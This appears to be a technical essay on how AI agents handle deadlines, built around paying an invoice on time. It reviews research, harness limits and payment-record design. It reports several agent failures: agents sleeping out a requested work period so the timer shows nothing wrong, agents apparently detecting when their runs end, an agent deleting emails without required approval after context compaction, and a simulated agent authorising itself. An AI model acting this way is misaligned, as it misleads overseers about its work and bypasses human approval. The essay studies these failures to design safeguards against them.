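Garikaparthi asked four older models to forecast how long they would take on 68 tasks, which mostly took seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. For the two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, it was 0.55 and 0.78 times, so they usually took longer than they expected. His summary that models overestimate by four to seven times therefore fits only the two OpenAI models. He also chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-sounding task was quicker. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two pairs, so it was probably judging by how hard the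 tasks sounded.

Overestimating how long a task will take is usually the safer mistake before a deadline, because it makes an agent start early. But it can also make an agent give up too soon. At 19:30 on 31 March, an agent that expects the 20-minute query to take an hour will think it can't start the transfer by 20:00. It might then report that the payment will be late and leave it until the morning, even though it could have paid on time.

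These forecasts also cover only the agent's own work. In an accounts department, the hardest delays to predict are often other people's, such as the bank's four hours or the manager's holiday. Garikaparthi points out that a model has no direct experience of these delays either.

### Warning that a limit will be missed

If an agent can't finish in time, it should say so while somebody can still do something about it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability in June 2026 with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The researchers first recorded each model doing a task without a limit. They then replayed the recording up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it to estimate a range for what it still needed or declare the task impossible.

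All five models were too optimistic. In each of the four test environments, every model underestimated the resources it still needed more often than it overestimated them. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they warned of failure only in the last 20%. On a set of search questions, three of the five scored zero at detecting runs that would fail.

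Late warnings can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. The success rate would fall by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

This study limited tokens and turns, and in a simulated warehouse also money, storage space and weeks of simulated time, but it didn't limit actual clock time. The error was also the opposite of the one in AgentTime, where the agents expected tasks to take longer than they did. The two studies used different models, tasks and units, so they don't show whether an agent at 19:30 would overestimate or underestimate its chance of finishing by 20:00.

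### Working for a requested time

The largest experiment in AgentTime tests whether agents can control how long they work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added to each task an instruction to work for a set time, such as a full 5 minutes, and to do the task as well as possible in that time. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with a different requested duration each time. The three durations were typically a factor of four apart, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and across all tasks they ranged from 1 minute to 60 hours.

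The agents worked inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and a timer outside it measured each run. An agent could check the time but couldn't see or change the measurement. The researchers removed the time limits of the original tests, so the agent decided when to stop unless it reached a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration requested for that task. They counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration.

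| Agent and harness | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | Factor of 1.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | Factor of 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | Factor of 2.86 | 0.24 |

The slope measures how much an agent's working time changes when it is asked to work longer on the same task. With a slope of *b*, asking for *k* times as much working time leads to about $k^b$ times as much. Working time rises in proportion to the requested time if the slope is 1 and doesn't change if the slope is 0. When asked to work 16 times as long, Fable worked $16^{0.24}\approx 1.9$ times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times.

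Longer requests went with harder tasks, so the useful comparison is between runs of the same task. Pooling all tasks raises Fable's slope to 0.59, but much of that comes from task difficulty. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after less than a third of the time. It responded more to the requested time on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve.

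To test whether the harness caused these differences, the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. The comparison covers 98 runs for each combination.

| Model | Usual harness: on time | Usual harness: slope | Swapped harness: on time | Swapped harness: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 0.92 | 27% | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5% | 0.07 | 1% | 0.23 |

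The model affected the slope much more than the harness did. The gap between the models was about 0.7 in either harness, while Codex raised the slope of both models by about 0.15. Astra's lower share of on-time runs in Claude Code is harder to interpret, because those runs also went through a different provider. When Astra stayed in Codex and only the provider changed, it was on time in 7 of 20 runs, down from 12.

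Fable sometimes counted from the wrong moment. In one run in Codex, it had 75 seconds for a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes, checked the clock for the first time, started counting the 75 seconds from then, and answered after 15 minutes. An agent that counts 30 days from the morning it reads an invoice makes the same mistake.

Ending on time also doesn't show that the agent was working until then. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished an agentic task (one that required tools) on time. Near the end, it was still doing productive work in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then explicitly put itself to sleep until the time was up. Three of Sol's 13 comparable runs also ended in sleep, while Fable was working in all four of its runs.

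Asking an agent to work longer usually did not improve its score. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest, and its score rose on only about a quarter. On one computer task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

A request to work for a full hour is a maintenance obligation, while "finish within the hour" is an achievement obligation. An agent that does the job properly in 20 minutes and stops has met a one-hour deadline, but in AgentTime it counts as early. Fable's 4% and Astra's 63% therefore don't show whether either agent meets deadlines.

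Astra's small overruns show the difference between filling a period and meeting a deadline. In the harness comparison, Astra ran past the requested time in all 54 of its Codex runs on science and general knowledge questions, usually by 10 to 20 seconds. That makes sense for an agent that has to fill the whole period, and 35 of the runs counted as on time. If the requested times had been deadlines, all 54 would have been late. Astra might have stopped sooner if it had been aiming for a deadline, but AgentTime didn't test that.

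Conversely, the sleeping runs would meet a deadline, since the work was done, but they break a duty to keep working, even though the timer shows nothing wrong. Someone who cares about the result should probably set a deadline and keep "work for an hour" for open-ended tasks where extra effort is likely to be useful.

The figures come from one run per task and duration, one wording of the instruction, and three agents from two companies, all at their highest reasoning setting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also caution that agents could use control over time in ways a developer might not want. They cite a September 2026 investigation of agents that apparently came from OpenAI's internal runs and used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end.

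### Finishing before the time runs out

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compare AgentTime with eight earlier evaluations, none of which ran agents in their ordinary command-line harnesses. The evidence on meeting a clock deadline therefore comes from simpler settings. One of the eight gave models a few seconds of clock time but rewarded them for using all of it. A set of simulated job negotiations comes closest to testing an ordinary deadline.

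In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a candidate. The two agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on matters such as salary, holidays and a start date. Each message took as long as it would to speak at 150 words a minute, and the agents had no clock. Reaching a deal in time is an achievement obligation, like paying an invoice.

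In the January 2026 results, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when it learned only the total time at the start. When every message also gave the seconds remaining, it reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). Its offers were about as generous in both cases, but the other side accepted them much more often when the model could see the time remaining.

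When the limit was 5 to 9 turns and there was no clock, the model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of cases, so it could negotiate. A turn limit is much easier to follow than a time limit because the model can count the messages in the conversation. It also removes the need to keep messages short.

But knowing the time left didn't fully solve the problem. In another condition, every message included a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency, but not the time left. This reminder led to more deals than the exact countdown. The model evidently had trouble turning a number of seconds into a decision to accept a reasonable offer. For an agent with an unpaid invoice, a field that shows "4 hours left" may likewise be less effective than an instruction to start the transfer now.

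The countdown led to a statistically clear improvement in five of ten model configurations. GPT-4.1 went from 45% to 72%, while Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning stayed at about 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, so its results don't show whether time was the obstacle.

Reasoning takes time, so an agent can miss a short deadline because it spent too long planning how to meet it. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens of reasoning for each message and managed only two or three messages per negotiation. Switching on reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's deal rate from 31% to zero when the model knew only the total time.

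In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether models could keep track of time if told to. The models still had no clock, and before each action they had to estimate how much time had passed and how much was left. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time stated once | Model told to estimate the time left | Time left stated in every message |
|---|---|---|---|
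| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The estimates helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest even more than the true figures did, gave GPT-4.1 a smaller benefit, and had no effect on GPT-5-mini. In a separate batch, repeating the original total in every message raised GPT-4.1 from 40% to 47%, compared with 68% for the countdown. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with the repeated total than without it. A way of presenting the deadline that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

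Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people under the same conditions, and a person with no clock might also misjudge four minutes of conversation. In a second, harder negotiation, at most 5% of attempts ended in a deal even with the countdown. The models they tested are also older than the ones in AgentTime, and an agent in Codex or Claude Code could have checked the time.

All of these tests cover much shorter periods than the 30 days for invoice 17. The longest period requested in AgentTime was 60 hours, and the session stayed open until the agent stopped work. If an accounts agent runs only when its harness starts it, the agent may be inactive for most of the month between receipt and deadline.

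## Where the way AI agents run breaks the legal model

An accounts agent that runs for six minutes every morning is active for about three hours in March. Legal rules on deadlines assume a debtor who is present all month, hears about the invoice, remembers it and has a reason to pay it. Logical models often also assume that payment happens at a single moment and that deciding takes no time. Each of these assumptions can fail for an AI agent, though several also fail for human staff.

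### The debtor can act on any day

A person with 30 days to pay can decide to pay on any of them. A language model produces text only when a harness calls it, so the agent does no work on invoice 17 between runs and can pay it on 12 March only if something starts a run that day. Anthropic offers cloud scheduled tasks for Claude Code, each with a saved prompt and the tools and accounts the agent may use. A schedule, a request from another program or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub starts a run, usually in a new session (a separate conversation).

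These tasks continue when the user's laptop is off, but they can stop for other reasons. If the task's connection to GitHub lapses, Claude Code skips its runs and turns the task off after 72 hours. It can also reject runs once the account has used its allowance. A run may also stop to ask for permission and wait until someone answers. If the agent asks on Friday 27 March and the finance director is away until 1 April, the payment is late even though the agent started on time.

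Claude Code can also schedule tasks inside an open session, but this suits a monthly deadline less well. According to Anthropic, these tasks run only while the program is open and idle, and a repeating task deletes itself after seven days. If the agent sets up a daily check on 1 March, the checks end on 8 March, 23 days before the 31 March deadline. A one-off reminder set for 31 March is lost if the session is closed that day and resumed on 1 April, because Claude Code doesn't restore reminders whose time has passed.

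Programs that run on the user's own machine can miss runs too. Anthropic's desktop tasks need an open app and a computer that is awake. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes the same limit in the data company's coding agent, Cortex Code. When the user reopens the app, Cortex Code performs the latest missed run of each task and discards the older ones. If the computer is off from 1 to 4 March, a task to "pay the invoices that arrived today" misses invoice 17 when it runs on 5 March, while a task to "check every unpaid invoice" finds it.

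A clerk who misses work because of illness or an office closure comes back without being told to, and a colleague can cover for her. A harness can mostly make up for an agent's lack of these safeguards by running the agent every day and alerting a person when a run doesn't happen.

### The debtor hears about the invoice

The 30 days start on receipt, whether or not anyone has opened the email. If invoice 17 arrives on 1 March and the agent first runs on 9 March, its obligation still began on 1 March and it has 22 days left.

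Some systems try to notify the agent of new events as they happen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a harness subscribe to notices of changes over an open connection. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, a harness can't resume an interrupted connection. The July changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also records the removal of redelivery for lost messages. If the invoice system sends a notice of invoice 17 while the connection is down, the protocol doesn't repeat it.

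A burst of events can cause a similar loss. Claude Code drops GitHub events that exceed an hourly limit. An invoice system with the same rule could lose invoice 17 if it arrived in a large batch on the first of the month.

A message can also reach the agent without having any effect. When another program starts a cloud task, it can include a message such as "invoice 17 has arrived, please pay it". Claude Code labels this message as untrusted, and the agent should ignore instructions in it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. This protects the company if someone steals the access code and sends a fake invoice. But if whoever wrote the saved prompt forgot to mention these messages, the agent may read a real request to pay invoice 17 and not act on it.

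Companies also lose post, and they still have to pay. It is probably safest for an agent to compare the mailbox with the ledger on every run, so that it doesn't depend on a notice.

### The debtor remembers

The law expects a debtor on 31 March to know about a debt that arose on 1 March. An agent that starts a new session every morning has only its saved prompt and whatever it can look up, so it loses what it learned about invoice 17 yesterday unless it stored it outside the conversation.

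Keeping one session open all month doesn't solve this. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing the conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary. The model receives only the shorter version from then on (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

*KVMem* (2026) expresses the loss in a formula. If *C* is the compaction step, two different histories can produce the same summary:

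$$C(H_1)=C(H_2),\qquad H_1\neq H_2$$

Suppose invoice 17 arrived on 1 March in one history and on 11 March in the other, and both summaries read "invoice 17 awaiting payment, 30-day terms". The deadline is 31 March in one case and 10 April in the other, and the model can't work out the right date from the summary. Dates are especially likely to be lost, because summarizing removes specific numbers and exceptions first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026).

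Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows a user's instructions after its context is compacted into a summary. They told an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to delete none until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions when it received a message such as "continue". The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Keeping the instruction in context therefore helps, but doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

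In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations, typically one at the start of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. In real coding sessions, however, compaction kept 81% of 269 instructions, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).

The kind of instruction probably explains part of the difference. In the coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Wang and colleagues tested instructions about how to carry out a task. By analogy, compaction would probably keep the accounts agent's instruction to "pay invoice 17" but be more likely to drop the condition "only after the director approves".

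A summary can also change the facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found 15 runs in which the summary changed the meaning of the task, and some others in which it carried forward an earlier choice or presented a partial result as complete. If the agent has prepared a transfer that still needs a second signature, the summary might read "invoice 17 paid". This is worse than leaving the invoice out, because the agent then has no reason to check the ledger, where it might otherwise find the invoice again.

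A harness can already prevent much of this loss. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of the user's constraints by using a separate program to extract them and add them to the summary.

### The debtor acts at the right time

An agent that still has the date of a deadline must also act on it. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the ability to carry out an intention later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes four parts of this ability: forming an intention, retaining it, recognising when to act, and acting.

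Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested this in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, an agent had to continue an everyday activity, such as making breakfast, and decide whether any of its delayed tasks was due. It could check the clock or its messages, but only if it chose to. They scored agents with

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of due tasks the agent performed, *FP* the number of actions it took that weren't due, and *FN* the number of due tasks it missed. An agent that makes 8 of 10 due payments and 4 payments that aren't due scores 16/22, or 73%.

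Across eight models, the ordinary set-up averaged 60.0%. The best set-up, in which agents could switch on a periodic reminder to check for changes, averaged 65.1%. The abstract attributes this figure to GPT-5.4, but that model's own best score was 79.1%. The models did worse on tasks they learned about on one day and had to perform on a later one, which are the closest to invoice 17. No set-up got more than 50% of these right. For tasks that someone had rescheduled or changed, the highest figure was 47.2%.

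A fixed reminder every 30 minutes helped agents notice tasks that depended on the clock, but the number of wrong actions across the eight models rose from 199 to 489. A to-do list reduced wrong actions to 134, but agents with the list performed 37.5% of the tasks that ran from one day to another, compared with 44.6% without it. An accounts agent needs a record of invoice 17, but the record alone may not make it pay on time.

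The test covers one invented week with only seven tasks that crossed from one day to another, and newer models might do better. People have the same weakness, and Liu and Gabriel cite older research that attributes about half of everyday forgetting to such failures. A harness can help by identifying invoices close to their deadlines and giving them to the agent, so the model doesn't have to notice the date itself.

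### There is only one debtor

In the invoice example, the company is legally the only debtor. But it may have several copies of its agent running at once, and each may have no information about the others. Claude Code starts a separate session for each GitHub event, so two updates to the same piece of code produce two independent sessions. If an accounts system worked this way and the supplier emailed invoice 17 twice, two sessions could each find it unpaid and send 4,650 euros.

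Colleagues may not be able to see each other's scheduled tasks. Anthropic's cloud tasks belong to individual accounts and aren't shared with colleagues, and Snowflake stores tasks separately on each machine. Two accountants could therefore each schedule the same payment run without knowing the other had. They could also each assume the other had scheduled it, and the payment would not be made.

Dividing work within one system has its own risks. In PM-Bench, Liu and Gabriel also tested a coordinator with three sub-agents (agents that handle part of a task for another agent). The sub-agents suggested what to check, and the coordinator decided what to do. Across the eight models, this arrangement made 1,661 checks, compared with 106 for the single agents, but it performed 10.7% of the tasks that ran from one day to another, about a quarter of the single agents' rate. The extra checks evidently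 didn't preserve the intention to act. The test doesn't show whether each sub-agent would leave a duty for another to perform, because only the coordinator could act.

Accounts departments have long kept two clerks from paying the same bill by assigning each invoice to one worker in a shared ledger, and an agent system can do the same. Each assignment needs a time limit, because otherwise a session that crashes after claiming an invoice would prevent every other session from paying it.

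### Payment happens at a single moment

The formulas in earlier sections treat payment as an event with one time, such as (*pay*, 20). An agent's payment has several stages. The agent requests a transfer, a tool passes the request to the bank, the bank acts, and a confirmation comes back. The connection can fail at any stage, as in this example from 30 March:

| Time | What happens | What the agent knows |
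|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | The agent requests a transfer of 4,650 euros | It has sent a request |
| 16:01 | The bank makes the transfer | Nothing new |
| 16:02 | The connection breaks before the confirmation arrives | The result is unknown |
| 16:03 | The harness repeats the request | The result is unknown |
| 16:04 | The bank makes a second transfer and confirms it | It has paid once |

The supplier now has 9,300 euros, but the agent's record shows only one payment. This can happen under MCP unless the payment tool guards against it. When a connection breaks, the harness must resend the request as a new one with a new identifier. The tool must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but it can't recall a transfer that the bank has already made.

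Not retrying is also risky. If the connection had broken before the request reached the bank, an agent that assumed success would leave the invoice unpaid. The agent therefore needs to ask the bank what happened before it does anything else.

Slow tools add another stage. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an official extension to the standard, a tool can answer a request with an identifier for a task in progress, and the harness uses the identifier to ask for the result later. Several features of this arrangement matter for payments:

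- "Completed" can include a result that reports an error, so a completed task doesn't prove that the supplier has its money.
- A cancellation only asks the tool to stop, and the transfer may still go through.
- The tool may delete the task's record once a set time has passed.
- The changelog removes the command that listed existing tasks, so a harness that loses an identifier can't use that command to find the task again.

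Suppose the agent orders a transfer on the afternoon of 30 March and receives an identifier before its session ends. When a new session starts on 31 March, the ledger still shows invoice 17 as unpaid. Without the identifier, the agent can't tell that a transfer is under way, so it may pay again. Under the extension, harnesses should therefore save identifiers in lasting storage.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post recommends that tools that need to link several calls give the model an explicit identifier to pass back. A payment tool could use the supplier and invoice number as the identifier and refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

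The overall run status can also be misleading. Claude Code marks a scheduled run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without reporting a failure, even if the agent couldn't complete the work. A monitor that treated this label as proof of payment would miss an unpaid invoice.

People face much of this uncertainty too. A clerk whose browser crashes after she clicks "send" doesn't know whether the bank received the order, and courts have had to decide whether a payment counts as made when the debtor orders it or when the money arrives. But she would probably check the account before clicking again, whereas a harness may automatically repeat the request within seconds.

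### Deciding takes no time

A timed transition system, a common model of software with deadlines, changes state instantly and stays in the same state while the clock advances. An agent in such a model could read the company's balance, decide to pay and start a four-hour transfer, all at 19:59 on 31 March, and the money would arrive at 23:59.

A real model might need three minutes to reason about the payment. The transfer then starts at 20:02 and the money arrives at 00:02, after the deadline. The account can also change during those three minutes. If the agent reads a balance of 5,000 euros and a 1,000-euro direct debit then goes out, the bank will reject a transfer that the account could have covered when the agent checked.

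The scheduler can add a longer delay. Claude Code starts a daily task inside a session up to 30 minutes after its scheduled time, so that many users' tasks don't run at once. A check scheduled for 19:45 could therefore start at 20:15, too late for the transfer. The check also waits until the agent has finished any request it is already handling.

People also take time to think, and three minutes of thinking rarely matters in a 30-day window. It matters when the agent leaves payment until the last evening. A harness can prevent this by starting the work days earlier, but the payment tool should still check the balance when it makes the transfer.

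### A sanction gives the debtor a reason to pay

Late fees and interest give a debtor a reason to pay on time. If the agent pays invoice 17 late and the supplier charges 40 euros, the company loses the money and the agent loses nothing. Anthropic's scheduled tasks also act under the user's name, so the supplier may not know that an agent was responsible.

The timing of the sanction weakens it further. The session that missed the deadline may have ended by the time the fee arrives in April, and the next session has no experience of the mistake. A clerk who causes a late fee doesn't usually pay it either, but she remembers the conversation with her manager and may worry about her job.

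An agent can try to avoid late fees even though it doesn't bear the loss. Its model may have learned in training to treat them as bad for its user, or its prompt may include an instruction to avoid them. But the fee can affect the agent's behavior this way only if the agent knows about it. Either way, the fee gives the company a reason to choose a better harness or supervise the agent more closely.

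### An agent that reasons about its deadlines

N-2APL, a programming language for software agents that predates language models, handles most of these matters explicitly. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, designed it for agents that weigh their obligations against their own goals. When a norm creates an obligation, a separate organisation program sends the agent a message, which for invoice 17 could be

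$$\mathrm{obligation}(\textit{agent},\ \textit{paid}_{17},\ \textit{end of 31 March},\ \textit{late fee})$$

The language guarantees that the message reaches the right agent, and it adds the obligation and its deadline to the agent's list of goals. The sanction determines the goal's priority. An agent built on a language model has no guarantee that it will receive the message or keep track of the obligation unless its harness provides one.

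The agent then looks for a plan that it can finish in time. A plan *π* passes the test if

$$ne(\pi)+et(\pi)-ex(\pi)\le dl(\pi)$$

where *ne* is the time at which the plan will next run, *et* is the total time it needs, *ex* is the time it has already run and *dl* is its deadline. At 19:30 on 31 March, a plan to settle a 20-minute query and make a four-hour transfer would finish at 23:50, so it passes.

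Suppose the agent must also reconcile the same account by 20:00. Reconciling takes 15 minutes, and the agent can't do both jobs at once. If it reconciles first, the payment finishes at 00:05. If it pays first, it misses the reconciliation deadline. The agent keeps the plan with the higher priority and drops the other.

This calculation depends on knowing how long each plan takes. Alechina and colleagues assume that these times are fixed and known in advance, and that the agent's internal steps are short compared with its external actions. But a language model's reasoning can take minutes, and its forecasts of its own working time are often wrong by a factor of two or more.

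N-2APL also simplifies the comparison of sanctions. An agent will accept any number of less serious sanctions to avoid one more serious one. If it has time to avoid either one 100-euro fee or five 40-euro fees, it avoids the 100-euro fee, and the company pays 200 euros. Alechina and colleagues accept this because no fast general method is known for finding the best overall schedule, whereas their simpler method remains fast as the number of plans grows.

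The language handles missed deadlines less well. At 20:01 on 31 March, a four-hour transfer can no longer arrive in time, so the agent drops the plan. Alechina and colleagues reason that further effort would be irrational because the sanction is now unavoidable. That makes sense for a wedding cake, which is no use after the wedding, but the supplier of invoice 17 is still owed its money. The organisation program would have to send the agent a new obligation to pay late, with its own deadline and a further sanction.

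## Specifying and monitoring a time-bounded instruction

A harness can make up for much of what an agent forgets or misses between runs if it records each invoice outside the model's conversation. Suppose invoice 61, for 4,650 euros, reaches a company in Berlin at 15:20 on Friday 4 December 2026. The company's rule for its agent and its contract with the supplier both allow 30 days from receipt for payment. Under the German counting rules, the deadline is the end of Monday 4 January 2027.

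### A record for each invoice

| Field | Entry for invoice 61 | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 30-day rule, version of 2 February | A later change to the rule alters old deadlines |
| Trigger and evidence | Receipt on 4 December at 15:20, with the mail server's log entry | The agent counts from the day it reads the invoice |
| Identifier | Supplier and invoice number | A copy becomes a second debt |
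| Onset | 4 December, 15:20 | The agent reports that the company owes nothing |
| Earliest payment | 4 December | The agent pays before it has a bill, or the bank returns the money |
| Deadline | End of 4 January, Berlin time and holidays, with the money in the supplier's account | The company and the supplier count to different moments |
| Proof of discharge | The bank's confirmation that the full amount reached the supplier | The agent marks an unpaid invoice as paid |
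| Repeated trigger | Same amount: keep all dates. New amount: ask a person | A copy moves the deadline, or a correction gets lost |
| After the deadline | Record one violation and pay as soon as possible | The agent drops the invoice on 5 January |
| Who may cancel or extend | The supplier. The finance director may reassign the task | The agent or a stranger ends the duty |
| Warnings | Accounts manager on 23 December, finance director on 29 and 31 December | The first alert comes too late to help |

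The harness can fill in most of these fields when the invoice arrives, without calling the model. Even if the agent doesn't run until Monday 7 December, the record will already have the right onset and deadline.

Onset and earliest payment are the same here, but they need separate fields for cases like the supplier that couldn't accept money until 11 March.

The deadline has to be a value that a program can compare with the clock. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payments agent that must report certain transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. In the policy as printed, the 15-day limit appears only in a comment, which the policy engine doesn't interpret, and the comment doesn't specify which event starts the 15 days. Another part of the program would have to supply both the limit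 and the starting event.

A date also needs a time zone. In winter, midnight in Berlin is 23:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a server that runs on UTC and stores only "4 January" would set the company's deadline an hour too late.

The agent shouldn't be able to close its own record. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuation flights. One rule let the agent release a casualty's record only after somebody had authorized the release, but the agent also had the tool for granting authority, so it could authorize itself. The researchers fixed this by logging who performed each act and counting only authority that came from someone else. The record for invoice 61 should therefore be closed by the bank's confirmation rather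 than by a note from the agent.

Joshi and colleagues describe ongoing work on a stronger form of proof, in which the recipient of a report or notice would issue a digitally signed receipt. A program could then look up every obligation, its deadline and the receipt that discharged it.

If the supplier withdraws the invoice, the agent's task and the company's debt both end. If the finance director takes the invoice away from the agent, the agent's task ends but the company still owes the money, so the record should stay open and pass to another person. Joshi and colleagues call a rule that waives a duty a dispensation. In their example, the payments agent doesn't have to report transactions with certain exempt customers. Their policies can also name the authority whose approval counts, so a message from anyone else has no effect. If an email postpones the deadline for invoice 61, the agent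 should likewise check that the sender has the authority to do so.

### The internal deadline

The agent has to start well before 4 January, because the payment needs a manager's approval and the bank takes time to move the money. Suppose approval takes up to two working days and a transfer takes one. The company also wants time for one retry. If the agent orders a transfer on Tuesday and it fails on Wednesday, the agent can order another on Thursday, so a retry adds two working days. These figures are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own. The internal deadline is then

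$$d_{\text{internal}}=d_{\text{legal}}-(b+r+h)$$

where *b* is the bank's time, *r* the time for a retry and *h* the time for human approval, all in working days.

| Step | Working days subtracted | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The money reaches the supplier | none | Monday 4 January |
| The agent places its last possible order | 1 | Thursday 31 December |
| The agent places its first order | 2 | Tuesday 29 December |
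| The agent asks for approval | 2 | Thursday 24 December |

The five working days span eleven calendar days, because two weekends and the public holidays on 25 December and 1 January fall between them. A program that subtracted five calendar days would request approval on Wednesday 30 December. If the manager approved on 4 January, the money would arrive on 5 January, a day late even though nothing had failed.

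The result depends on whose calendar the program uses. In Berlin, 24 and 31 December aren't public holidays, but many offices close. If the company and its bank are closed on both days, the agent has to ask by Tuesday 22 December. The result also depends on what counts as payment. If ordering the transfer by the deadline were enough, the agent could wait until Monday 28 December to ask, four calendar days later than if the money has to arrive by the deadline.

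The record should store the internal deadline separately from the legal one. An agent that misses the internal deadline of 24 December hasn't broken its promise to the supplier, and it can usually still pay on time. If it asks for approval on 28 December and gets it on 30 December, the money can arrive on 31 December, but there is no time left to retry. An agent that treated 24 December as the legal deadline might report a violation that hasn't happened, or give up while it could still pay.

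The internal deadline also determines when warnings are useful. If the agent hasn't asked for approval by Monday 21 December, the harness can start a run for invoice 61 alone. If the agent still hasn't asked on 23 December, the harness alerts the accounts manager, who can approve the payment directly. The finance director gets a warning at noon on 29 December if the bank has no order, and another at noon on 31 December if the bank hasn't confirmed the payment. The second warning leaves her only a few hours to act, so it should probably be a phone call.

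The agent can ask for approval on its first run instead of waiting until 24 December, and it should do so unless the company wants to hold on to its cash.

### Three histories

A program can run without errors and still contain the wrong rule. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4 translate four legal statements from English into code. Three translations ran but encoded the wrong rule. Two of those put obligations on the wrong people, and the third measured compliance with the wrong geometry. Another error he reports is leaving out when a rule applies.

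Newer models may do better. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for a customer service agent, and the agent performed as well with them as with rules written by people. But those rules didn't include deadlines like the one for invoice 61, so a company should have a person check the record's settings and test them on a few histories with known answers.

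In the simplest history, the agent first runs on Monday 7 December and asks for approval. On 8 December the finance director asks what the company owes, and the record shows 4,650 euros payable by 4 January. The manager approves on 9 December, the agent orders the transfer on 10 December, and the bank confirms on 11 December that the supplier has the money. The confirmation discharges the obligation and cancels the remaining warnings. When the monitor checks the deadline at the start of 5 January, it finds proof of payment and reports nothing.

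In another scenario, the supplier resends the invoice on Monday 14 December, before the company has paid. The supplier, invoice number and amount all match, so the harness adds the second email to the existing record and keeps the deadline of 4 January. The agent pays on 17 December, and another copy arrives on 21 December. The identifier now matches a discharged obligation, so the agent sends the supplier the bank's confirmation and does not pay again.

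In case two sessions process the two emails at the same time, the database has to reject a second record with the same identifier. An instruction to check for duplicates wouldn't be enough, because both sessions could check before either had written a record.

In the last history, approval comes late and the agent orders the transfer on the last date that leaves time for a retry.

| Time | What happens | Status in the record |
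|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 29 December, 10:00 | The agent orders the transfer, using the identifier as its reference | Ordered |
| 10:01 | The connection breaks | Outcome unknown |
| 10:05 | The agent asks the bank about the order and gets no reply | Outcome unknown |
| Wednesday 30 December, 09:00 | A new session reads the record and asks the bank again | Depends on the bank's reply |

If the bank has the order, the agent waits for confirmation. If the bank never received it, the agent orders the transfer again on Wednesday and the money arrives on Thursday. If the bank still doesn't reply, the agent can safely repeat the order only if the bank treats two orders with the same reference as one. Otherwise the finance director should phone the bank before the last ordering time on 31 December.

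The separate status of "outcome unknown" keeps the session on Wednesday from paying again or assuming that the payment went through.

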